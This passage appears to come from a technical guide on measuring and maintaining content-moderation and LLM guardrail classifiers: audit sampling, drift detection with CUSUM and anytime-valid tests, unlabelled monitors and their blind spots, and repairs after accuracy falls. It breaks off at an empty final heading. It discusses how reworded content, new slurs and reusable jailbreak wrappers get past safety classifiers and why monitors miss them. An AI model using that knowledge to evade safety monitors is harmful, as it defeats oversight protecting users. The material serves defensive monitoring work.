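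Lykouris and Weng object that reserving a fixed part of reviewers' time for labelling wastes capacity when traffic fluctuates. That is a good argument against fixed hours, but the system can use a fixed sample by drawing random items every day and leaving them until reviewers are less busy. A late label is still good for measurement. Reviewers must label every item eventually, because skipping those from busy days would bias the sample towards quiet days.

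### Meta's bandit system

Review outcomes can also change which items enter the queue. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (2022) describes an early system of this kind at Meta. The company used many risk models, some built by hand and some learned from data, to flag content for review. The system combined the models' outputs into a single ranking score, giving more weight to models whose flags were more reliable. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices, updated the calibration as the kinds of violation changed.

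Such a system must explore by sometimes sending reviewers items that don't currently look like the best use of their time. If a risk model gets a low weight after a few bad flags, the items it flags drop out of the queue, and reviewers can no longer discover that it has improved. New models have the same problem because they start with no record.

A common solution is to rank models by an optimistic estimate, such as the upper end of a confidence interval. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 60 of 100 flags from model A but only 2 of 5 from model B. A has the higher average, but the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 77% for B and 69% for A, so B's flags go to reviewers first. If B is still at 40% after 50 reviews, its upper limit falls to 54% and A's flags go first.

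Meta's approach increased its main metric for moderation effectiveness by 13%. This is good evidence that updating the weights was worthwhile for Meta, but it doesn't mean that the system found 13% more harm or made 13% fewer mistakes.

Lykouris and Weng describe the Meta system's exploration as a form of optimism, and argue that optimism alone collects too few useful labels. An optimistic rule admits a post for review when the review might prevent a mistake on that post, but does not account for how the label could improve later automatic decisions. Their algorithm adds a priority slot for posts whose labels would help settle whether to keep or remove similar posts. Only one post can hold the slot at a time, so these posts cannot fill the review queue. In simulations, the algorithm did better than optimism alone.

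Neither method replaces a random sample of passed items. A bandit that chooses among risk models can't learn about content that none of them flags. Lykouris and Weng's slot stops collecting labels for a type once the algorithm is confident about it, so a later change within that type could go unnoticed.

### Appeals and user reports

Appeals and user reports bring reviewers items that the classifier's scores would have kept out of the queue. They help correct individual mistakes, but their number depends on how often users choose to appeal or report.

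The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many removals were wrong. Suppose 10% of automatic removals are mistakes, as in the running example, and that users appeal 10% of wrongful removals but only 1% of correct ones. Over ten days, the company removes 5,000 items and receives 95 appeals, 50 of them against wrongful removals. If those 50 succeed and the rest fail, the success rate is 53%, more than five times the true error rate. If the company then makes the appeal button easier to find, the number of successful appeals may double even though the classifier hasn't changed.

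User reports can reveal confident misses. They cover harm unevenly, however, and groups sometimes organise mass reports against people they disagree with.

A team can still use reports without biasing its estimate of recall by treating reported items as a separate stratum. Suppose users report 2,000 passed items a day, including 20 of the classifier's 100 misses. Reviewers check all 2,000, which takes 100 reviews for each miss found, and estimate the other 80 misses from a random sample of unreported items. If the sample included reported items, the team would count the 20 reported misses twice and estimate a total of 120 instead of 100.

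## Detecting that a classifier has become less accurate

An audit measures a classifier's accuracy only for the period the sample came from. Automated monitors give early warning of some later changes, but confirming that recall has fallen takes many new labels.

### Four kinds of drift

Traffic drifts when people start posting different things, such as harmless slang that resembles a threat. Prevalence drifts when harmful posts become more or less common but look the same as before. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) and other statistical papers call this label shift. The meaning of harm changes when the correct label for the same post changes, because the operator rewrote the policy or a phrase became a slur. Adversaries also reword harmful content to get past the classifier.

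The table applies an invented example of each to the running example, where precision is 8.3% and recall is 90%.

| Change | Precision | Recall | Effect on calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmless traffic doubles the false-positive rate to 2% | 4.3% | 90% | Too high for the new traffic |
| Prevalence doubles to 0.2% | 15.3% | 90% | Too low: 10% should now be about 18% |
| A new rule bans 500 more items a day, of which the classifier already flags 100 | 9.2% | 67% | Too low for the newly banned items |
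| Adversaries reword 20% of harmful items, and the classifier catches 30% of those | 7.2% | 78% | Too low for the reworded items |

Precision is a poor guide to what has changed. It rises under the new rule, although the classifier now misses a third of all harm, and it almost doubles when only prevalence changes.

Real changes often combine several kinds of drift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of an epidemic, in which a disease becomes more common while mutations change its symptoms. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether errors have increased, whatever kind of drift caused the increase.

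### The label cost of detecting a fall in recall

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of noticing that recall has fallen from 90% to 80%, using a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of harmful items it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196,

or about 200 before the fall and 200 after it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a uniform sample has to include about 200,000 items to contain that many, which is 3,300 hours of review per period at one minute per item. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 680 harmful items per period.

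A large audit at launch reduces the number of labels needed for every later comparison. If the team already knows that recall was 90%, it needs only about 86 harmful items from the new period.

### Control charts, CUSUM and ADWIN

Teams that label continuously can use methods from factory quality control. Suppose experts find 50 randomly sampled harmful items a week and record how many the classifier missed. (The same numbers apply to a classifier with 90% precision if experts check 50 flagged items a week, which is far cheaper.)

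A control chart raises an alarm when one week's result is more than three standard deviations from the mean. At 90% recall, the classifier misses an average of five of the 50 items, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the alarm goes off at 12 or more misses. False alarms occur about once every 310 weeks. The alarm takes an average of 3.5 weeks to go off if recall falls to 80%, and 16 weeks if recall falls only to 85%.

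The chart is slow because it ignores earlier weeks. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k),

where x_t is the number of misses in week t and k is a value between the normal number and the number the team wants to detect. Here k is 7, and the team raises an alarm when S reaches 6. In this example, recall falls to 80% after week 3.

| Week | Misses | Misses − 7 | S |
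|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | +4 | 7: alarm |

No single week reached 12 misses, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. With these settings, CUSUM produces a false alarm about once in 300 weeks, about as often as the chart. But it detects a fall to 80% in 2.6 weeks on average and a fall to 85% in about eight weeks.

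ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't require the team to choose a size of change in advance. It keeps a window of recent results, tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ sets the false-alarm rate. This flexibility costs labels. With 200 harmful items in each part and δ at 5%, the two miss rates have to differ by 23 percentage points. For a 10-point difference to count, each part needs about 1,200. Practical versions use a tighter threshold but still need several times as many items as a single planned comparison.

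A control chart on F1 can raise an alarm when only prevalence has changed, because F1 depends on prevalence. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical method for separating these alarms from those caused by a change in the meaning of the labels. At one setting, the method correctly identified 93% of alarms caused by prevalence and 86% of those caused by a change in meaning. But once prevalence had fallen to 5%, the chart detected a later change in meaning in only 3% to 19% of runs, because too few positive items arrived. The prevalence of harm in the running example is fifty times lower than 5%.

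### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate is valid only if it is run once. If a team reruns it every week on all the labels collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten weeks and 32% after fifty. Testing each week's labels separately raises the chance to 93% over a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated continuous checking with a standard confidence bound and found that the false-alarm rate quickly exceeded the intended 10%. Dividing the allowed false-alarm rate among the planned checks keeps the overall rate within its limit, but makes real changes harder to detect.

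Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the team checks the results. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the classifier is still as accurate as it was.

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. For each harmful item the classifier misses, multiply the stake by 2. For each one it catches, multiply by 8/9.
3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

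If recall is still 90%, the stake doesn't grow on average, because it doubles on the 10% of harmful items the classifier misses and shrinks to 8/9 of its size on the 90% it catches (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1). By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If recall is 80% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 70 harmful items. A smaller fall takes longer to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for this family of methods. With these bets, a fall to 85% takes nearly 800 harmful items.

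Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this idea into a monitor for any bounded measure of error. They calculate an upper limit for the error rate at launch and a lower limit for the average error rate since then, updating the lower limit as labels arrive. An alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The method works with delayed labels and requires no assumption about the kind of drift.

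Its main weakness is that it is slow to detect changes that come long after launch. After ten months with a 10% miss rate and two months at 20%, the average since launch is only 11.7%. The betting test has a similar problem, because its stake typically shrinks to about a fortieth of its starting value after 100 harmful items at 90% recall and then has to recover. Starting a new test at regular intervals reduces the delay. CUSUM has a similar effect because its total can never fall below zero. With either method, the team can no longer guarantee that it will probably never have a false alarm, only that the average time between false alarms will be long.

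### Detecting changes with fewer labels

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster test that is also designed to ignore harmless changes in traffic. For each new labelled item, the test calculates how unusual the model's error is compared with its errors on older items, then tests whether unusual errors are becoming more common. If the inputs drift mildly, it gives more weight to older items that resemble the new ones. A parallel test on the inputs alone helps to diagnose the cause of an alarm. If only the main test raises an alarm, the meaning of the labels has probably changed.

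On three tabular datasets, WATCH detected such changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled items, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's anytime-valid test. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods restarted regularly (102, 156 and 143 items for WATCH, and 111, 154 and 193 for the other test). WATCH also tests for any change that a shift in inputs can't explain, which is easier to detect than a rise in error above a set tolerance. These delays don't apply to changes in recall, because a random sample of 116 items from the running example would have only an 11% chance of containing any harmful items.

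Faster detection can also mean more mistakes. In *What Changed?* (2026), a re-implementation of WATCH detected sharp changes within 34 to 51 items. The paper's own monitor took 500 to 1,650 items longer, but it raised no false alarms and missed no changes in the same runs.

An LLM judge can shorten the delay a little. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to monitoring, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. In the test, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone, so the delay fell by about 12%. More accurate judges gave earlier alarms. The experiment generally allowed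 a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a monitor whose alarms lead to expert review.

### Monitors that need no fresh labels

Unlabelled monitors are cheap enough to run on all traffic, but each relies on an assumption about how mistakes show up.

| What it tracks | Assumption | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | New errors change the scores noticeably | Rare harm that scores like harmless content |
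| Distribution of embeddings (a model's numerical representations of items) | New errors come with unfamiliar content | Familiar content with a new meaning |
| Accuracy estimated from scores | Scores are still well calibrated | Confident mistakes |
| Errors predicted by a second model | New errors resemble old ones | Errors of a new kind |

A monitor that uses no labels cannot detect a change in what counts as harmful if the traffic stays the same, because any statistic calculated from the inputs will behave as before (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026). In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), swapping the labels of tabular data without changing the inputs lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the monitor did about as well as with no shift. The danger is greater when users turn a harmless phrase into a slur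 than when an operator rewrites its own policy, because the operator knows about its own change.

A common way to compare a classifier's old and new scores is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor based on this statistic with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 items, it detected the shift after about 40 items on average.

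These results provide little evidence about gradual loss of accuracy, because the traffic in each run switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In one of the five conditions, the software cut long prompts short, and two-thirds of them reached the classifier with only harmless text. The monitor in that condition was therefore mostly detecting a new style of harmless text.

Rare harm is much harder to detect. In the running example, the reworded content in the first table reduces daily flags by 1.1%, from 10,890 to 10,770, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The rewording changes the score distribution at the threshold by 0.012 percentage points. A KS test would need about 257 million items from each period, or 257 days of traffic, to detect that change.

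Comparing the embeddings of old and new items can reveal new topics or writing styles even if the classifier's scores stay the same. Using the comparison to adjust for drift, as WATCH does, is less reliable for text. When Leong tried a similar reweighting, it failed without any warning for three of the four classifiers. The embeddings had thousands of dimensions, so a simple model could separate old and new items perfectly, and the resulting weights carried no useful information. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped in the one kind of shift Leong rechecked.

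**Estimated accuracy.** If scores are well calibrated, adding up the scores of passed items estimates how many harmful items were missed, and adding up the scores of flagged items estimates how many were caught. In the running example, these sums are 100 and 900, so estimated recall is 90%, which is correct. But if the classifier gives reworded harmful items scores near zero, those items add almost nothing to the estimated misses. Estimated recall would stay at about 89% or 90% while true recall fell to 78%.

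In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. Accuracy fell to 52%, about the level of guessing on their balanced data, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. A monitor tracking average confidence on a busy platform would detect a 12-point fall, but that fall would greatly understate the loss of accuracy.

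The noise may also have been larger than the paper suggests. The paper equates a noise level of 0.02 with rotating an embedding by about one degree, but independent noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions would rotate it by about 31 degrees. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about real model updates. A team can easily catch this kind of failure by rerunning its existing gold set whenever the underlying model changes.

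*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict where the first is wrong. It uses labelled data to choose a cut-off for predicted error above which at least 80% of items have large actual errors, then tracks the share of live items above that cut-off with an anytime-valid test. Sandoval and Topcu feed similar estimates for safety classifiers into CUSUM tests.

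The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. In Amoukou and colleagues' tests on tabular data, predictors that explained less than 30% of the variation in error could still pick out 40% to 90% of the large errors. The monitor detected 83% of harmful artificial shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years, it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though 2% of its alarms were false.

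Control of false alarms depends on the share of items the predictor wrongly marks as errors not rising, and a new harmless topic that looks difficult could raise it. The calculation also leaves out errors the predictor fails to mark. The artificial shifts favoured the method because the researchers removed certain groups only from the first model's training data, so the predictor could learn that the model did badly on them, which would be impossible for a code word that didn't exist when the predictor was trained.

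### DriftGuard's five signals

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, combine several monitors for toxic comments. Their system compares a new batch with a reference batch on five signals:

- the overall distribution of text, measured by short sequences of characters
- attacks on identity groups, using human annotations
- the model's uncertainty
- how much toxicity the model predicts
- missed toxic comments as a share of all comments, which requires labels

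If any signal exceeds its own threshold, DriftGuard updates the model on 800 recent examples, chosen mainly from likely misses, likely false flags and uncertain cases.

The researchers tested it on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. They trained a model on earlier comments and tested the model on 6,500 from 2017. They also trained a model on the Jigsaw toxic-comment data and tested that model on 3,000 examples from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

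On DynaHate, uncertainty, predicted toxicity and misses all triggered an update. On Civil Comments, only identity attacks and misses did. These two signals rely on human annotations or labels. The three that need neither stayed below their thresholds. The overall text signal didn't trigger an update in either test.

| | Recall before | Recall after | Missed toxic comments, share of all comments |
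|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5% | 87.8% | 7.7% → 6.1% |
| DynaHate | 71.1% | 85.2% | 15.9% → 8.1% |

DriftGuard's update cut missed toxic comments by about a fifth on Civil Comments and about half on DynaHate. Xin and colleagues also tried a simpler update on 800 random examples, half toxic and half harmless, which raised recall to 85.0% and 81.7%. They report that this update missed fewer toxic comments than DriftGuard's, but that is inconsistent with its lower recall on the same test sets. Its recall implies that missed toxic comments made up 7.5% and 10.1% of the test sets, more than with DriftGuard's update, so DriftGuard's selection of examples did help.

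Some or even most of the DynaHate gain could come from moving the threshold. The researchers set a new threshold for the updated model, aiming for 85% recall, but left the original model with its old threshold. The reported recall and accuracy also imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%.

The paper reports no test without drift, so DriftGuard's false-alarm rate is unknown. DriftGuard's threshold for missed toxic comments is a rise of 0.5 percentage points. If both batches contained 6,500 comments, chance alone would produce a larger rise in about one comparison in eight. The same threshold could never be reached on the running example's traffic, because misses would be 0.1% of items even if the classifier missed all harm.

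### Why a random audit has to keep running

Harmless drift often changes traffic more than harmful drift does. Suppose flags in the running example rise from 10,890 to 11,780 a day. Prevalence may have doubled with recall still at 90%, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 1% to 1.09%. Either change would add about 890 flags a day, which is far more noticeable than the fall of 120 when adversaries reword their posts.

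Podkopaev and Ramdas found similar mismatches in image recognition. They tested three distortions of handwritten digits, and only shifting the digit consistently harmed the model, although people would probably consider it the mildest distortion. In another simulation, a standard test for any change in the data responded in much the same way to slow drift whether or not the drift was harmful.

More monitors also mean more false alarms. If five signals were monitored in each of 24 languages, and each signal had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per week, there would be at least one false alarm in 70% of weeks. Leong found that false alarms increased 5.4-fold on varied traffic when the thresholds came from a narrower sample. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong will start to ignore the alarms.

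A standing random audit avoids these problems because it measures errors directly. The sample from the previous section, 1,000 random passed items a day, would contain about 9 misses per quarter at 90% recall and 18 at 80%. If the team raises an alarm at 15 misses, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 82% chance of detecting the fall in recall. Misses would also double if prevalence doubled, but then confirmed harmful flags would double too, so the team needs to look at both.

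This audit requires 91,000 labels a quarter and could still take months to detect a moderate fall in accuracy, so automated monitors are worth running to catch sudden changes sooner. When a monitor raises an alarm, experts can label an extra random sample of the affected traffic. The audit should continue even when the monitors raise no alarm, because they may miss a new slur or a well-disguised attack entirely.

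## How many new labels a repair takes

When an audit confirms that a classifier has got worse, the team needs labels to fit a repair and more labels to test it. In published experiments, fitting took between zero and about 3,000 new labels. Testing on live traffic can take far more, because the random sample must contain enough harmful items.

| Repair | What it can fix | What it can't fix | New labels for fitting, in published tests |
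|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Scores that have all shifted up or down | Harm that scores below most harmless content | None, given 1,000 stored harmless prompts |
| Refit the score map | Wrong probabilities after a change in prevalence | The same | 50–200, where harm is common |
| Add a correcting layer | Confident mistakes that the classifier's internal state reveals | Harm that the internal state doesn't distinguish | 300–1,200 |
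| Retrain | New kinds of harm, if the training data cover them | Vague rules and wrong labels | From 30 examples plus synthetic data to about 3,000 |

It makes sense to try the repairs in order, because the later ones need more labels and change more of the classifier's behaviour. A team that already knows the classifier's misses have scores near zero can skip the first two repairs.

### Moving the threshold

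Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether a classifier stays accurate without new labels when the language model it monitors is updated. Their classifier is a small model that reads the language model's internal activations, with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. They replaced the language model with a newer release and left the classifier and threshold alone. In 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false flags a day in the running example. In the comparison where the rate at least halved, recall also fell, from 74% to 37%.

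The classifier still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but its scores had shifted while the threshold stayed the same. The probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The repair scores 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target, with no new labels. But the repair may not restore the old recall. In the case with the largest rise in false-positive rate, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair.

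The stored prompts also have to be harmless. With a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts stored by mistake can push it above all the other scores. Recall fell below 2% in a simulation of this error. An expert could guard against it by rereading the 30 highest-scoring stored prompts, which takes half an hour.

Unlabelled live traffic is a poor substitute for the stored set. One tested version kept the threshold at the same rank among recent prompts. When the harmful share of those prompts rose from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up.

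### Refitting the score map

If only prevalence has changed, the classifier's ranking is still good but its probabilities are wrong. The correction multiplies the odds by a constant, so the team has to estimate only one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) estimates that this takes 50 to 200 labelled examples, and cites work in which 50 recovered most of the lost calibration.

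Those figures suit outcomes that are common. In the guide's worked example, 35% of items are positive, so 50 labels would include about 17 positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even 200 random labels would probably include no positives.

Labels on flagged items are more informative. They can help show which of the two explanations given earlier accounts for a rise of 890 flags a day: doubled prevalence or a slightly higher false-positive rate. Among 200 flagged items, experts should find about 31 harmful ones if prevalence has doubled and 15 if the false-positive rate has risen instead. This test assumes that recall hasn't changed, which labels on flagged items can't confirm.

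Reweighting fails when the correct labels themselves have changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that decide only high-confidence cases. When requests outside one system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, its precision fell to 75%. Reweighting restored precision to 94%, but the system then decided only 46% of cases. When the correct labels changed and the traffic didn't, reweighting had no shift in traffic to correct for. Fresh labels restored precision to 91% after a mild change of this kind, but the system then decided about half as many cases. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system decided none.

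A single map can also be too crude if the same score means different things for different topics. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) groups similar items into clusters and uses a small labelled sample to rescale an existing detector's scores. The method is meant for teams that can label some unsafe examples but too few to train a new classifier.

### Adding a correcting layer

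Neither a new threshold nor a new map can separate two items with the same score. The classifier's internal state may still differ between them, and Sandoval and Topcu's Regime-Conditional Verification uses this difference to find mistakes.

1. The classifier gives its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".
2. One of two small linear models, called probes, reads the classifier's internal state. One handles only "safe" verdicts and the other only "unsafe" ones.
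3. Platt scaling turns the probe's output into a probability that the verdict is wrong under the operator's policy.
4. If that probability is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

A "safe" verdict is wrong only if it misses harm, and an "unsafe" verdict only if it blocks something harmless. The two verdicts have separate probes because different features of the internal state may reveal each mistake. Separate probes gave more correct verdicts than a shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons, but separate calibration maps made almost no difference.

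Across three classifiers and two datasets, the system caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had missed. A version that used only the classifier's score did much worse. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, it caught 22% of the misses, compared with 70% for the full version. The classifier gives most of the harmful items it misses a confident "safe" score, so the score does little to identify them.

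The probes can also teach a classifier a new rule. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause that treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two classifiers had never learned this rule, and on one dataset their recall on it was about 12 points lower than on familiar rules. The probes cut the gap to less than two points.

The extra catches sometimes came with more false flags. For one classifier, the false-positive rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and a rise that large would add about 70,000 false flags a day in the running example. The probes were trained on datasets where harm is common, so an operator would have to adjust their probabilities to match how common harm is in live traffic before letting them reverse verdicts.

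### From the alarm to an accepted repair

The alarm uses the same probes. The monitor counts the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts that the probes flag as doubtful, keeping a separate count for each, and a CUSUM test adds up any excess over normal traffic. To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu mixed ten categories of harm that were new to the probes into recorded traffic, one at a time. The share of new material rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items.

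The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, roughly 420 items from the new category had arrived. It raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams. A simpler monitor that compared score distributions detected all 100 campaigns slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms.

An attack share of 11.5% is very high for a large platform. In the running example, a new kind of harm that doubled total harm would make up only 0.1% of traffic. The experiment gives no evidence that the monitor would detect it.

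After an alarm, the repair proceeds as follows.

1. The team labels 300 recent items and refits the probes on them.
2. It tests the result on another 300 labelled items that no fit has used.
3. It accepts the repair if recall is no more than five points below its level before the drift and the false-positive rate no more than five points above.
4. If the repair fails, the team labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times in all.
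5. If every attempt fails, it retrains the classifier.

A repair takes 600 labels if it passes on the first attempt and 1,500 if it fails completely. Out of 100 simulated episodes, 64 passed on the first attempt and 79 passed within the budget. The median episode used 600 labels, and the mean was 870. Including the labels used in failed episodes, the average was about 1,100 labels per successful repair.

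A repair counts as "successful" here if the system met the standard, even if it didn't improve. Recall rose in 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The old probes already had a median recall of 79% on the new traffic in these episodes. The paper gives the minimum acceptable recall for only one episode, where it was 76%. If the minimum was similar in the others, many of the episodes needed no repair.

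The test was noisy. In that episode, the 300 test items included 47 harmful ones, so each harmful item missed lowered measured recall by more than two percentage points. If recall before the drift was 81%, a fully recovered system would fail such a test about 17% of the time, and one whose recall had fallen to 71% would pass about 25% of the time.

Adding more labels for fitting repaired few additional episodes. Sandoval and Topcu reran all 100 episodes without a budget, using every suitable item in the dataset, which allowed 1,817 to 3,720 labels in the episodes that never passed. The number of repaired episodes rose from 79 to 87. Eleven of the 21 earlier failures now passed, but five of those used a different sample with no more labels than the budget had allowed. Three earlier successes now failed. The median change in recall from 300 labels to the maximum was zero.

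The researchers also ran five chains in which one new harm followed another. These produced twelve accepted repairs, most of which took 600 labels. Three chains ended when a repair failed, and two when a new harm set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the harm was getting past the classifier. This is another reason to keep a random audit running.

Each accepted repair in a chain also set the standard for the next one. With a tolerance of five points, four repairs in a row could lower recall by 20 points without failing a test. An operator should compare each repair with the original standard.

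### The single fine-tuning case

Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier in only one episode, which involved disinformation. Thirteen audits had used up all 3,720 available labels, and recall on the test block was still 73%, the same as at the start. They then fine-tuned the classifier on 480 of those labels, which took about six minutes on one GPU, and repeated this with five random seeds.

Fine-tuning raised the classifier's own recall by 6.3 points, but it pushed the false-positive rate over the limit in four of five runs on a larger test set. With refitted probes added, all five runs passed. On 1,290 items from outside the episode, fine-tuning turned four to eight correct verdicts into wrong ones and corrected about as many.

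However, the original classifier with refitted probes also passed on the larger test set of 2,820 items, 573 of them harmful. It had failed earlier because the 300-item test was too small to be reliable. The case therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary. It is better evidence for using more labels for testing, since thousands went into refitting probes that may already have been good enough.

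### Converting 600 labels into expert hours

At one minute each, 600 labels would take an expert 10 hours, and 1,500 would take 25. With two reviewers and a tie-breaker, the totals would be 22 and 55 hours, based on the 2.18 judgments per item calculated earlier. GPT-5-Nano supplied the study's reference labels, so they took no expert time.

The judge agreed with human labels on 93% of items in the dataset used for the repairs, and the probes learned its mistakes along with the policy. WildGuard's agreement with the human labels on that dataset fell from 98.7% before correction to 95.7% afterwards, though the first figure is inflated because WildGuard had trained on part of the dataset. Expert labels might produce better probes, but experts also disagree with one another, and the study can't show how many of their labels a repair would take.

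The estimate of expert time is too low because the drift was simulated. The simulation controlled how much new material entered the traffic, and the audits were drawn from the same mixture, in which roughly one item in six was harmful. If only 0.1% of an operator's traffic is harmful, finding 47 harmful items, the number in that small test, would require labeling about 47,000 random items, which would take 780 hours. Weighted sampling would reduce this, and the labels for fitting can come from review queues and user reports. Even so, ten hours is closer to the time needed to label a convenient set of items than to the total time needed to repair a classifier for rare harm.

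### Retraining on new examples

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real deployment at the security company Sangfor, which uses a small language model as a classifier to screen chatbot traffic. When staff confirm a new way of disguising harmful requests, or a harmful topic that the classifier doesn't cover, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. For a new topic, the harmless items are about that same topic, so the classifier has to learn the difference between, say, promoting gambling and discouraging it.

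An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. This is good evidence that a few dozen confirmed examples can be enough to start a repair. But someone first has to find those examples, which often come from customers or internal attack exercises. The two hours also don't include an audit of live traffic.

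A repair can also need more labels than it has training examples. The update that Xin and colleagues tested trains on 800 comments, but choosing them requires labels that show which candidate comments are toxic. On the DynaHate data, they used a pool of 3,000 labelled comments, half for choosing training examples and half for setting the threshold, so the repair took closer to 3,000 labels than 800.

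### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

A classifier can also label its own training data. In self-training, the current version labels all new traffic, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They studied reusable jailbreaks, in which the same wrapper text works with many harmful requests. A detector trained on the first month of human labels missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

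Weekly self-training prevented nearly all of this decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as a detector retrained every week on human labels. Without retraining, the detector missed 4.2%.

The result depended on the starting labels. The next table gives miss rates at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on its own labels |
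|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

After one week of human labels, self-training helped only if it was frequent, and self-training every two months didn't help at all. After a month of labels, the interval mattered less, and monthly self-training did as well as weekly self-training on the last month of data. If prompts arrived evenly, a week of labels was about 550 items and a month was about 2,400, including roughly 390 jailbreaks.

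Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by retraining on only the prompts the detector was least sure about. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the miss rate rose from 0.2% with all prompts to 2.2% with the most uncertain half and 3.2% with the most uncertain tenth. The detector that was never retrained missed 2.0%. Uncertain items are good candidates for expert review, but a classifier's own labels for them are the most likely to be wrong. Most of these experiments ran only once, so small differences between their results mean little.

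Several features of the data favoured self-training. The researchers drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from fewer than 80 wrappers, choosing wrappers according to their popularity on a website at the time, so the same texts kept recurring with new requests inserted. The data are also three years old, and the study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Attackers who tested their prompts against the detector could change them much faster.

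### When self-labelling fails

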